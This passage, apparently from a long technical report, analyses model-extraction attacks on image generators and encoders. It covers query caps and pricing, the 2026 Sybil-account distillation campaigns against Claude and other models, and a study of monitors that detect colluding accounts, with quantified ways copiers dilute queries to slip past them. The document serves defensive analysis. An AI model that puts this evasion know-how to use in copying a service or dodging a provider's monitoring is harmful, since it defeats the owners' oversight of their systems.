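| 256 × 256 | Transformer | 20.49 | 25.06 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | Original | 26.19 | 1.10 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | Small autoencoder | 25.47 | 2.48 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | Transformer | 21.95 | 7.65 |

Buzovkin and Shilov ran real photos through the public encoder and trained each replacement decoder to recover the photos from the encodings, so they never used the original decoder's output. The better design came close to the original on large pictures but did badly on small ones. The results show that a decoder can be learned from pairs of encodings and photos, but not how many pairs a copier would need.

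*NanoSD* (2026), which shrinks Stable Diffusion for image restoration, has a training step much closer to an attack. A small decoder and the original decoder receive the same codes, and the training penalises differences between their pictures, pixel by pixel and in the features of a recognition network. A copier with a chosen-code service could compute both penalties. The step also has a term that uses real images, which the copier would have to supply.

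Few copiers of a commercial service would get this far, because the codes normally stay inside the service. *RAPID* describes the usual arrangement for text-to-image services, in which the provider returns only the decoded picture. Its attacker imitates the whole service, of which the decoder is only the last stage. If the service uses a published VAE, the copier already has the decoder.

Hugging Face's *Getting Started* guide to remote decoding describes a service that decodes users' own codes, for people whose graphics cards lack the memory to do it themselves. Its four decoders come from Stable Diffusion v1, Stable Diffusion XL, Flux and HunyuanVideo. Anyone can download them, so nobody needs to copy them through queries. A company that offered the same service for a private decoder would give copiers much better data than random images. It could avoid this by sampling the codes itself.

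### Whether the service adds the decoder's noise

A VAE decoder defines a distribution over images for each code. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this distribution is often a Gaussian that treats every pixel independently. The network computes the mean, and a service can return either that mean or a random sample around it. The calculation below is for the affine decoder, and no one has checked it on a real VAE.

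If the service returns the mean, the same code always gives the same picture, and the 513-query method works. If the service returns a sample, every pixel carries random noise and the copier has to average it out. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* gives the expected squared error of a linear fit to noisy data as

σ²d / (T − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and T is the number of random examples. (This leaves out b, which adds little.) With d = 512 and noise of 10 brightness levels out of 255, the copy's typical error per pixel would be:

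| Queries | Typical error, in brightness levels |
|---|---|
| 1,025 | 10 |
| 5,633 | 3.2 |
| 51,713 | 1 |

Accurate copying would thus take about a hundred times as many queries if the owner added noise. But honest customers would get grainy pictures, so the owner has good reason to return the mean instead.

Even then, the answers aren't quite exact, because image files usually round each pixel to a whole number. With the one-place-at-a-time method, the rounding errors add up to about 9 levels on a typical code. Fitting 5,633 random codes instead would reduce this to about 0.09 levels. The figure of exactly 513 therefore holds for unrounded outputs. With rounding, a few thousand is more realistic, even for an affine decoder.

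### If the user can upload images

Some services give access to a VAE's encoder. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes a remote service that turns a user's image into a latent code, for public models. The most similar attacks target other image encoders, which Oliynyk and colleagues list among the less-studied targets.

A compression experiment suggests that information can be stolen through a VAE's encoder, which Sun and colleagues had thought hardly feasible because the encoder's codes are so random. In *Distilling Latent Manifolds*, Chu, Wang and Jin (2026) trained a 2 MB network to imitate the 34 MB encoder of Flux, an image generation model. The small network's only training targets were codes drawn at random from the large encoder's distributions, and it learned to output a single fixed code for each picture. Training took 100 minutes on one graphics card and used at most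 1.28 million pictures, a number Chu and colleagues didn't try to minimise.

They tested the small encoder by decoding its codes with a VAE decoder and comparing the results with the original pictures. At 256 × 256 pixels the PSNR was 24.97, against 28.28 for the large encoder, which corresponds to typical pixel errors of about 14 and 10 out of 255. When they enlarged the pictures fourfold before encoding, the scores rose to 36.20 and 41.71, although the small encoder had never trained on pictures above 256 × 256. In learning to reproduce the large encoder's codes, it had also come to work better on larger pictures, as the large encoder does. Random codes didn't prevent imitation here, though an encoder with much noisier codes might be harder to copy.

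A service could also run the whole VAE and return only a reconstruction of each upload. Kina (2026), in *On the Failure of Boundary-Seeking Distillation in Bottlenecked Generative Architectures*, tested something similar on an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks a VAE's random codes, and left VAEs to future work. The autoencoder compressed each handwritten digit to 12 numbers, and Kina trained a copy half its size without using any digit images. The best of five methods fed random noise through the original and trained the copy on the outputs. It is also the only one that wouldn't need access to the original's internals.

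The copy matched the original on 85% of pixels, but methods that got almost none of the strokes right still reached 82%, because most of a digit picture is background. On the strokes, the overlap between the two models' outputs was only 0.19, where 1 would be perfect, so random noise is evidently a poor substitute for real pictures.

A copier would normally upload photos instead, as Szyller and colleagues did, and should get much better pairs. It's less clear why anyone would do this, because the correct output is close to the uploaded photo. Someone with a large collection of photos can therefore train a VAE to reconstruct them without sending any queries.

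## The query cap: where to set it and what it costs each side

To prevent copying, a query cap has to be lower than the number of images needed to make a copy, but it also has to be higher than the number honest heavy users need, or the provider will lose customers. One of the attacks described above used 50,000 random faces to copy a generator, and another used only 2,000 cartoons to copy a commercial filter. A cap can meet both conditions for some generators but not for others.

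### The case for limiting queries

Hu and Pang tested several ways of altering a generator's output, mainly to keep a copy from getting close to the target's training data. They saw little an owner could do, except limit queries, against someone who just wants to copy the generator itself. They reasoned that a copier can always train a model on the images the generator returns, and that more images give a better copy.

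The evidence comes from copying the PGGAN face generator with between 10,000 and 90,000 of its images. The copies improved with more images, but by less each time. When the copy was also a PGGAN, its accuracy score improved from 4.93 at 50,000 images to 4.44 at 90,000, while the target's own FID was 3.40. The last 40,000 images therefore closed about a third of the gap that remained at 50,000.

A cap of 70,000 would hardly affect this copier. The cap would have to be well below 50,000, where each missing image reduces the copy's quality more. Even there, the copy gets worse gradually, so the owner also has to decide how bad it must be. The curve covers only one kind of target, small pictures of faces, and a copier with a better training method would have a different curve.

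Nobody seems to have tested a query cap as a defence on a working image generator. Hu and Pang inferred its value from their curve. Jiao (2024), in *Model extraction and defenses on generative adversarial networks a comprehensive survey*, lists query limits among the existing defences and warns that sophisticated attackers can get around such defences. The survey leaves the economics of attack and defence to future work. A proper test would have to measure how good the copies are under the cap and how many honest customers reach it.

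### What the images cost

Hu and Pang estimate that 10,000 queries would cost $13.50 and 90,000 would cost $133.50. They based this on the price of Google Cloud Vision, which charged $1.50 per 1,000 requests after a free 1,000 each month. That service analyses images rather than generating them, so its price is weak evidence of what a generator's owner would charge.

The table below adds prices from two real image services: OpenAI's $0.016 for a small picture in January 2023, and Imglarger's $0.09 for a cartoon.

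| Images | At Google Cloud Vision's price | At $0.016 each | At $0.09 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $1.50 | $32 | $180 |
| 10,000 | $13.50 | $160 | $900 |
| 50,000 | $73.50 | $800 | $4,500 |
| 90,000 | $133.50 | $1,440 | $8,100 |

The images could cost 60 times the published estimate, but a company that wants to sell a rival service could still easily afford them, so ordinary prices won't deter serious copiers.

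An owner could raise the price until copying no longer pays. Suppose a copy is worth $100,000 to the copier. If making the copy takes 50,000 images, the owner has to charge more than $2 per image. If it takes 2,000, the price has to be above $50, which very few customers would pay for a cartoon of themselves.

### Lifetime caps, monthly caps and prices

A lifetime cap limits how many images an account can ever request. It's the strictest option, but it eventually shuts out loyal customers. With a cap of 1,000 images, someone who makes 100 a month has to stop after ten months.

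A monthly cap lets a legitimate customer keep using the generator indefinitely, but it also lets a copier wait for the next month's allowance. Charging per query doesn't limit the number of queries, but a copier saves nothing by splitting the work among several accounts, unless each new account comes with free images.

Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the number of queries an attack needs from the attacker's query budget, the number they can actually send. A cap is an attempt to push the budget below the number needed. If a copy needs N images, the copier can get them when

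N ≤ cap × accounts × periods

For a lifetime cap, the number of periods is 1. With a cap of 1,000 a month, collecting the images takes:

| Images needed | One account | Fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 months | 1 month |
| 2,000 | 2 months | less than 1 month (40 images per account) |

Fifty months is a real obstacle because the owner will probably have replaced the generator several times by then, leaving the copier with a mixture of images from different versions. But a copier with fifty accounts avoids this problem, and copying campaigns in 2026 used thousands of accounts. The cap does almost nothing against the smaller attack, even if the copier has only one account.

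Limits per minute follow the same formula and are much weaker than they look. A limit of ten images a minute protects the servers from overload but doesn't prevent copying, because it allows 14,400 images a day. A single account could collect 2,000 images in under three and a half hours and 50,000 in about three and a half days.

### Is there room for a cap?

The formula also gives the highest cap that would work. Suppose a copy is worthless after a year, because the owner will have released something better. The cap then has to satisfy

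honest heavy use per month ≤ cap < N / (accounts × 12)

which gives these upper limits, in images per account per month:

| Images needed | One account | Fifty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4,166 | 83 |
| 2,000 | 166 | 3 |

An honest business, such as a print shop that turns 100 customers' portraits into cartoons every day, needs about 3,000 images a month, and only the first of the four limits allows that many. If the cap has to account for a copier with fifty accounts, even a limit of 83 images a month might annoy an enthusiastic hobbyist, and a limit of three would make the service close to useless.

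Turning such customers away also costs the owner money. At $0.09 per picture, the print shop would spend $270 a month. With a cap of 1,000, the owner loses $180 of that, the same amount the copier would pay for 2,000 pictures. An owner can reduce the loss by giving known businesses a higher cap under contract, but then has to check who they are.

The published attacks differ widely in how much a cap of 1,000 a month would slow them down:

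| Attack | Images | Months with one account |
|---|---|---|
| Szyller and colleagues, anime filter | 80,000 | 80 |
| Hu and Pang, PGGAN faces | 50,000 | 50 |
| Szyller and colleagues, Monet filter | 10,000 | 10 |
| Szyller and colleagues, super-resolution | 2,650 | 3 |
| Mi and colleagues, each commercial cartoon filter | 2,000 | 2 |

Most of these numbers are upper bounds on how many images a copy needs, so fewer might be enough. Mi and colleagues, for example, didn't look for the number below which their imitations would fail. An owner who sets the cap just below a published number may therefore still allow far more images than a copy needs.

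Query caps look more effective against some attacks on classifiers than against the copying of generators. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attackers who have no suitable pictures and have to invent their queries need, on average, more than 100 queries for every image in the target's training set. For a training set the size of CelebA, that would be over 20 million queries. Hu and Pang's copier needed one query for every four training images, or one for every 60 when the target was StyleGAN. The generator supplies realistic pictures, so the copier doesn't waste queries on noise.

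Large services have also let individual buyers take far more images than these attacks need. *ShareGPT-4o-Image* collected 91,000 pictures from OpenAI, and *Pico-Banana-400K* collected roughly 400,000 from Google. Any limits the two companies had at the time didn't prevent this. The buyers may have had special arrangements, but many customers of a general-purpose service have honest reasons to buy in bulk, and a low cap would hurt them most.

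A small consumer service can set a low cap more easily. Hardly anyone needs thousands of cartoon selfies a month, so the owner could limit each account to 100 a month and lose few customers. An attacker with one account would then need 20 months to collect 2,000 images, but could still collect them faster by opening more accounts.

### Better attacks need fewer images

A cap that is low enough today may be too high in a few years, because the number of queries needed to copy a generator depends on the copier's skill. Zhao and colleagues describe how attackers use the answers to earlier queries to choose more informative later ones, and so need fewer queries. This works only when the attacker can upload pictures or choose latent codes, because every request is the same if the service returns random images. For classifiers, *DiMEx* (2026) reports that generating queries with a pretrained image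 generator beats earlier GAN-based attacks by over 16% when the attacker can send only a few queries.

Better training helps a copier whichever queries the service accepts. Mi and colleagues' improvements helped about as much as doubling the number of queries. Much more work on learning from few images has come from researchers outside model copying, who want to generate pictures of rare subjects such as unusual diseases. A copier can use the same methods.

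A GAN with too few training images usually fails because its discriminator memorises them. The discriminator can then label any new image as fake, so the generator learns little from its output. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes the usual remedy, which is to alter images at random before they reach the discriminator, for example by shifting, recolouring or partly blanking them. Real and generated images have to be altered in the same way, because altering only the real ones would train the generator to produce altered images.

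The choice of alterations matters too. If the program turns every face by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability, the discriminator can't distinguish a generator that makes upright faces from one that makes upside-down faces, so the copy may produce either. If the program does this to only half of the faces, 62.5% of the real faces remain upright, and a generator can match that share only by making upright faces.

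Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), one of the methods in the survey, adjusts how often the program alters images. It can measure memorisation as

r = (average score on training images − average score on held-out images) / (average score on training images − average score on generated images)

where the scores come from the discriminator. If the averages are 2.0 for training images, 0.5 for held-out images and −1.0 for generated ones, then r = 1.5/3.0 = 0.5. A value of 0 means no memorisation, and at 1 the discriminator treats unfamiliar real images just like fakes. The program alters more images when r is too high and fewer when it is too low. A copier could use some of the collected images as the held-out set.

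Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data*, compared several of these methods. Their own also shifts the discriminator's internal features in directions in which those features naturally vary, which may correspond to changing a face's expression or background. The table gives FIDs for StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, without any such help, for a simpler method called DiffAugment, and for the new method:

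| Training images | StyleGAN2 | DiffAugment | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,336 faces from artworks | 66.97 | 27.45 | 27.35 |
| 1,000 flowers | 120.47 | 47.09 | 29.76 |
| 1,000 paintings | 100.35 | 49.25 | 44.70 |
| 160 cats | 79.04 | 41.84 | 33.22 |
| 100 photos of Barack Obama | 69.01 | 48.85 | 39.41 |

In each case, most of the improvement comes from DiffAugment, which has been available to anyone for years. The lower rows deserve some scepticism because the researchers scored each model against the images it had trained on. A model that memorised 100 photos would score very well but be no use as a copy.

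The experiments on larger sets are closer to a copier's situation. With 5,000 CelebA faces, the new method reached an FID of 22.75, against 28.13 for the same network without it. With 10,000 faces, the scores were 22.32 and 32.74. The new method did better with 5,000 images than the network without it did with 10,000. But the network without it got worse with more data, which suggests chance or too little training affected the results. On 5,153 cat pictures, the new method improved the FID from 25.49 to 10.21.

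Ordinary training settings can also make poor use of a small dataset. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) started from settings for a large collection of faces, which relax a penalty on the discriminator as training goes on. With these settings, the discriminator tended to memorise the medical images in the first fifth of training. Making the penalty weaker early and stronger later improved the best FID to 66.7, and a larger change in the same direction improved it to 60.0.

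Nobody seems to have remeasured Hu and Pang's curve with any of these methods, so we can only guess how far they lower N. They should help most at 10,000 images or fewer, the range where a cap is supposed to hurt the copier. If they cut the requirement from 50,000 images to 5,000, a copier with one account and a cap of 1,000 a month would need five months instead of more than four years.

### Starting from a pretrained model

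A copier can need even fewer images by starting from a public generator of something similar. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Turn Toward Better Alignment*, started with a StyleGAN2 that could already generate faces and trained it to generate a new subject from only ten images.

A generator adapted to only ten images may lose the ability to produce anything else. To prevent this, the method feeds the same latent codes to the original and adapted generators and compares their internal features. Each new picture should correspond to the original picture for the same code, and pictures that resembled each other before adaptation should still do so afterwards. A sketch generator thus keeps the original's variety of faces and learns mainly the drawing style from the ten sketches. Before comparing the features, the program rotates those of the new pictures with a matrix learned during training,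 so that a general change of style doesn't count as an error.

| New subject | FID, plain fine-tuning | FID, new method |
|---|---|---|
| People in sunglasses | 55.97 | 24.98 |
| Sketches of faces | 53.42 | 33.05 |
| Babies | 101.58 | 37.16 |
| Faces from artworks | 76.81 | 46.03 |
| Cats | 64.68 | 53.91 |
| Dogs | 151.46 | 97.22 |

Adding the rotation improved the FID for babies from 46.33 to 37.16. With the same method, a diffusion model did better than StyleGAN2 on every subject, so a copier who starts from a newer kind of generator might need even fewer images.

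These FIDs are much too high for a close copy. In Hu and Pang's main experiments, which used 50,000 images per copy, the copied face generators had accuracies between 4.93 and 17.32. Differences in datasets and picture sizes are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Ten images are enough to imitate a style but not to reproduce how often a generator produces each kind of face, though that may not matter to a copier who only wants to sell similar pictures.

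The starting point also has to be related to the target, as the results for dogs suggest. Yang, Wang and colleagues list a score of 35.75 for a pretrained StyleGAN on the 100 photos of Obama, better than any model trained from scratch. On 389 dog pictures it scored 61.03, worse than the 50.66 of the best model trained from scratch. A cap therefore protects a generator of unusual things better than a generator of faces, for which good public models exist.

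This kind of training doesn't need much computing power. *EndoFSA* (2026) adapts a generator of normal medical images to produce abnormal ones, using 10, 50 or 100 examples and 3,000 training steps on a single graphics card. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) describes people fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on as few as 20 to 50 images in under an hour.

Mitra, Kyriakakis and colleagues (2026) leave the pretrained generator unchanged in *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model*. They find the latent codes that best reproduce a few hundred example images, then train a small network to produce more codes like them. This network has 440,000 parameters, about 1.6% as many as the generator. One of their test sets contains 317 cartoon faces. A copier could do the same with 317 images from a cartoon service, but only if a public pretrained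 generator can already produce something close to those cartoons.

### Images the cap doesn't count

A cap limits new requests. It has no effect on images that are already public, and Hu and Pang's basic attack works just as well on those. If P of the images a copier needs are available elsewhere, the condition becomes

N − P ≤ cap × accounts × periods

If the owner publishes 10,000 sample images, the 50-month collection shortens to 40 months, and with 50,000 published the cap no longer slows that attack.

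Customers also publish images on social media, in advertisements and in shared collections, and an owner who forbids this makes the product much less useful. *ShareGPT-4o-Image* and *Pico-Banana-400K* released their images as public datasets, so anyone can train on them without querying OpenAI or Google, even if those companies later introduce a cap.

Public images aren't a perfect substitute for queries. People tend to post the pictures they like best, so a copy trained on public images would learn their taste along with the generator's behaviour. This would reduce the copy's fidelity, but its pictures might look better on average, as happened when Hu and Pang filtered out the target's worst images. Someone who wants to sell pictures could well prefer such a copy.

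For image translation models, a posted cartoon is much less useful to a copier without the original photo. The copier can still train a CycleGAN, which needs no matched pairs, but loses the pairs that made these models easy to copy. Services often publish matched pairs themselves, in before-and-after advertising. Spingarn and Michaeli needed only one such pair to imitate some microscope models. A few dozen pairs probably wouldn't be enough on their own to copy a face cartoon model, but a copier who starts from a public cartoon model could use them to learn the style and save the capped queries for the cases where the copy still goes wrong.

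## Query limits and thousands of accounts: the 2026 campaigns and a test of detection

The fifty accounts in the earlier examples are Sybil accounts, which one party runs while posing as many separate users. In 2026, companies that sell access to language models described networks of several thousand such accounts.

### Campaigns run through thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with the company's language model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They allegedly wanted the answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. That is about 670 exchanges per account on average, so a cap of 1,000 a month per account would have done little to stop them unless a few accounts made most of the requests.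 One proxy network, which resold access to Claude, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Later campaigns differed greatly in how much each account did. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September:

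| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | 1 day | under 860 |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | under 6 |

A limit of 100 requests a day would have forced Alibaba to spread its peak traffic over about 30,000 accounts. It would have had little effect on Moonshot, whose accounts averaged few requests a day. According to Anthropic, these requests came from Moonshot's customers, who thought they were using its model, Kimi. Moonshot passed the requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

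Anthropic can count accounts and requests on its own servers, so those numbers are probably sound, but outsiders can't easily check which company was behind each campaign. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name most of the same companies in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI developers. They describe traffic spread over many providers and routes, and software that switches routes when a provider blocks one. A White House memo in April had made a similar accusation about proxy accounts (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Google has also reported a campaign against its Gemini model, which Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries.

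All these campaigns targeted language models. The advisory lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The campaigns are evidence of how many accounts a determined copier can get, but they don't show that anyone has copied an image generator this way.

A query cap would still give an image service little protection. At the rate of Moonshot's relay, about 30,000 requests a day, a copier could collect the 50,000 images used in Hu and Pang's main experiments in under two days. The 2,000 cartoons that Mi and colleagues used for each commercial filter would take about an hour and a half. A small service would surely notice 30,000 extra requests a day, but a copier could send them more slowly. Spread over 24,000 accounts, 50,000 images come to about two per account, which is too few for any owner to set as a cap.

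A copier may be able to use a network of accounts that someone else runs. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts Alibaba used, which suggests that the operators of these networks serve several clients.

### Why monitors of single accounts miss this

Providers also look for copiers by monitoring each account's queries. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, and VarDetect, the VAE-based monitor by Pal and colleagues, both analyse each user's queries separately. An attacker who splits the queries among many accounts, so that each account's share is small and looks ordinary, leaves very little for such a monitor to detect.

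Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, gives a formula for how little. Take a score for how tightly a set of queries clusters, on a scale where independent, ordinary queries average 1. If a whole campaign scores S and the attacker divides it at random among K accounts, each account scores about

1 + (S − 1)/K

In a laboratory test on an image classifier, campaigns of 10,000 queries had detection scores between 26 and 30. When a campaign with a score of 26 is divided among 100 accounts, each account scores 1.25. Many honest users score higher than that because they have favourite subjects.

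Such monitors can still make copying harder. Khilar cites a result showing that SEAT, another monitor of single accounts, forces an attacker who adapts to it to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. A campaign that would have taken 50 accounts would then need 190 to 800. That might deter a lone copier, but the networks described above had more than enough accounts.

### Looking for accounts that act together

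Khilar, an independent researcher, asked whether a provider could find such a group of accounts from their queries alone. The study assumes that payment and network data have failed to link the accounts. The provider doesn't know how many accounts belong to the group, but it has every query and a record of past weeks.

The ordinary traffic came from WildChat, a public log of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each scrambled internet address as an account and designed the monitor using about one million messages from 98,331 addresses. The final test used 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that were not used in the design. Khilar inserted 50 colluding accounts into each test week. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each, and none sent more than a typical user. In the simplest campaign, they all sent questions from a published collection of maths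 problems.

The monitor works in four steps:

1. Turn each query into a list of numbers that reflects its topic, and combine an account's lists into one topic profile.
2. Compare the profile with the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic, so that popular topics don't count as suspicious.
3. Search for a group of accounts that deviate from ordinary traffic in the same way.
4. Score that group, and raise an alarm if the score is higher than in about 99% of past weeks.

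The third step was the hard one. Khilar's first version gave more weight to accounts that deviated further, so individual honest users with narrow interests could skew its results. A better version compares only the directions of the deviations.

Suppose each account's profile has two numbers, which measure how much more than usual it asks about maths and about programming. One colluder has the profile (4, 3). A second mixes in enough ordinary questions to halve its deviation, so its profile is (2, 1.5). An honest programmer has the profile (−6, 8). The first version multiplies each profile by itself and by the others. The largest product is the programmer's with itself, (−6)² + 8² = 100, while the colluders' product with each other is only 4 × 2 + 3 × 1.5 = 12.5.

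The second version sets every account's product with itself to zero and divides each remaining product by the lengths of the two profiles involved. The two colluders then get 12.5/(5 × 2.5) = 1, the highest possible value, and the programmer gets 0 with both of them. Before the comparison, the program subtracts the week's average profile so that a topic everyone is discussing doesn't make all accounts look alike. Mixing in ordinary questions makes a colluder's deviation smaller but doesn't change its direction, so the group still stands out.

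### What the monitor caught

Khilar set both versions to raise false alarms in 1% of cases, and counted a campaign as caught only if the alarm disappeared when the campaign was taken out. On the 17 later weeks they caught these shares of campaigns:

| Campaign | First version | Direction-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions only | 86% | 100% |
| Half maths, half ordinary questions | 0% | 57% |
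| Real users' questions, with extra maths | 0% | 4% |
| Real users' questions at random | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms without a campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% |

A third version, which scored several groups each week, caught 97% of the simple campaigns. Tests of single accounts caught at most 1% of them in the weeks used for design. Khilar's comparison used a generic single-account test, not PRADA or VarDetect, but the same problem would affect those two methods.

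These results come from conditions that favour the monitor. The 50 colluders made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. When Khilar lowered their share to 2.5% or less, no version was both sensitive and free of frequent false alarms. In mixed populations of up to 10,000 accounts, the first version increasingly picked the wrong group, although the colluders would still have scored above the alarm threshold if it had picked them.

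On a large service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 colluders would make up 0.05% of the total. On a small cartoon service with 300 active customers and 50 fake ones, the colluders would make up 14%, which is within the range that Khilar tested successfully. The method may therefore suit small services better, although they are less likely to have anyone who can build it.

A person needs to check the alarms, because the monitor detects a group with an unusual shared interest but doesn't detect the reason for it. When Khilar simulated ten accounts belonging to an honest customer working through a standard maths test, the direction-based version raised an alarm every time. When a campaign grew gradually, the monitor's record of past weeks came to include it, and the direction-based version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. The other two versions detected almost nothing.

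Another weakness is that Khilar treats each internet address as an account. People in one office or household may share an address and look like one unusually busy customer, and one person may appear under several addresses. Khilar worked alone, and nobody has repeated the study on a company's own logs. But Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published the outcomes, including the 74 that failed. That record, and the single test on weeks of data kept aside, make the results more credible than those of a detector tuned and tested on the same data.

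### The price of going unnoticed

Khilar also measured how useful each campaign was to the copier by training a small language model on the questions and answers the campaign would have collected. The model initially solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. Training on 3,000 questions from the simple campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every monitor raised the score by 4.4 points, or 42% of the simple campaign's gain, and another raised it by 2.2 points.

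Ordinary questions helped the copier blend in, but the model learned nothing about maths from them. A campaign in which half the questions were ordinary therefore taught the model about as much as a pure maths campaign half the size.

The exact figure of 42% is not very reliable, because it comes from one model, two training runs and 400 test problems, where 4.4 points is about 18 problems. The training answers also came from existing datasets and logs, not from live queries to a target.

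A copier who starts with a better model may lose nothing by disguising their queries. Khilar repeated the experiment with a model that already had some skill at maths, and it gained 9.8 points from only 100 questions, whether or not they looked natural. It mostly needed to learn how to present its answers. A copier who starts with a pretrained face generator seems to be in a similar position, since the generator only has to learn the target's style. No one has measured this for images.

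### When honest users behave the same way

Detection has a mathematical limit that no improvement in the monitor can remove. Suppose that in a share π of ordinary weeks there is an honest group whose queries follow exactly the same statistical pattern as the copier's, independently of everyone else's. Khilar proves that if a monitor raises a false alarm in at most a share α of ordinary weeks, it catches the copier with probability at most

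α/π

The proof takes one line. A week with the copier looks exactly like an ordinary week in which the honest group is present, so the monitor must raise an alarm equally often in both:

P(alarm, given the copier) = P(alarm, given the honest group) ≤ P(alarm in an ordinary week)/π ≤ α/π

If such a group appears in 50 of 100 ordinary weeks, and the monitor may raise only one false alarm in those 100 weeks, it can flag the group in at most one of the 50. It will therefore catch the copier at most 2% of the time. If the honest group appears every week, the limit is 1%, the same as the rate of false alarms.

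The limit is weak when honest lookalikes are rare. If α = 1% and a group of lookalikes appears in 5% of weeks, the monitor could catch at most 20% of campaigns. If the group appears in 1% of weeks or fewer, the formula sets no limit. To know what monitoring can achieve, a provider therefore has to find out how often such groups appear among its own customers.

Khilar expects relayed requests, like those Moonshot sent to Claude, to be the hardest case in practice. They come from real people with ordinary reasons for asking, and there were fewer than six per account per day. If each account's traffic matches a real user's pattern, the limit applies. An account that mixes requests from many people might still look unusual, since one person rarely switches among so many subjects. Khilar didn't simulate this and considers it the most important experiment still to do.

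### Requests for random images

Khilar's proof doesn't depend on the kind of model, so it should apply to image generators too. What follows is an untested inference from the proof.

If a generator returns random images on request, every query is the same. The owner's log records the account and the time but nothing about what the user wanted, because users can't ask for a particular image. The topic profile in Khilar's first step would be identical for every customer. A monitor can still compare how many images accounts request and when, but if those match too, it can't use the queries to distinguish a copier from an honest customer. The copier's accounts look like a few more honest customers, which any growing service gains all the time. The α/π limit then comes close to α, which means the monitor does no better than raising alarms at random.

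The copier also escapes the choice between useful and ordinary queries. Khilar shows how severe that choice can be for a copier of language models. If a share p of honest requests happens to be useful to the copier, then n ordinary-looking requests contain pn useful ones. Raising the share from p to c makes each request slightly suspicious, by an amount of about (c − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), and an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch needs a total of ln(1/α). The number of useful requests the copier can add, n(c − p), is therefore at most about

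√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

In WildChat, 1.48% of requests were about the relevant kind of maths. At 1,640 requests a week for 12 weeks, n is 19,680. A copier who behaves like an ordinary user gets 291 useful requests, and with α = 1% the formula allows about 51 more. For a generator of random images, p is 1, because Hu and Pang's copier can train on any image the service returns. All 19,680 requests are then useful, so the copier has no reason to send unusual ones.

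Matching the volume of honest customers does cost the copier accounts. Suppose a typical customer requests 30 images a month:

| Images needed | Accounts for one month | Accounts for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,667 | 139 |
| 2,000 | 67 | 6 |

A service with a few hundred customers would notice 1,667 new ones in a month, even without knowing which were fake. It would have more trouble noticing 139 that stay for a year, and a large service might miss either. A cap above 30 images a month per account doesn't change these numbers. It only forces the copier to use each account as a customer would, which a patient copier would do anyway.

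If a service accepts latent codes, a monitor can also check the codes in each query. Honest users presumably draw theirs at random, so the codes in the 513-query method for an affine decoder, which are zero everywhere but one place, would stand out. Hu and Pang's attack needed only random codes, which would not help a monitor tell an attacker from an honest user.

### Uploaded pictures carry more information

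An image translation service sees the pictures its users upload, so a monitor like Khilar's can compare them. Mi and colleagues sent portraits from a public collection to the cartoon filters they copied. If a copier spread 2,000 such portraits over fifty accounts, each account would upload 40 different people's faces. Someone who turns selfies into cartoons for fun probably uploads the same few faces repeatedly. A monitor might detect a group of accounts that never repeat a face, and the service's owner could also check uploads against well-known public collections.

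But some honest customers would look similar. A print shop whose staff use several accounts also uploads pictures of many strangers, and a school might upload a whole year group in one afternoon. Khilar's test on the image classifier suggests how much such customers can interfere with detection. The test simulated honest users, including some clusters of ten accounts that kept returning to one kind of picture. These clusters scored between 83 and 159, while whole attacks scored 26 to 30 on the same scale. With 20 colluders among 100 accounts, the monitor caught every campaign when there were no honest clusters, but none when there was a single tight one.

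A second set of tests in the same study still worked with one cluster in the smaller population, because it checked for pictures that were hard for the classifier to assign to a class. A cartoon filter doesn't sort pictures into classes, so its owner couldn't use this signal directly.

The trade-off between secrecy and usefulness is also likely to be milder than it was for maths. Someone copying a cartoon filter wants ordinary portraits, which are what most customers upload. Photos that resemble those uploads may even make better training data, since Szyller and colleagues' copy of an anime filter did poorly on selfies after training on celebrity portraits.

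Watching for longer makes any remaining difference easier to detect. If a campaign makes a week's scores differ from normal by D, measured as relative entropy, the best possible monitor takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average to detect it. At α = 1% that is 4.6/D, or about nine weeks for a difference of 0.5 and almost a year for 0.1. A copier who needs 50,000 pictures over many months therefore runs a real risk of discovery, but the risk is smaller for one who needs only 2,000 and can finish in a month.

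### Linking accounts by payment and network data

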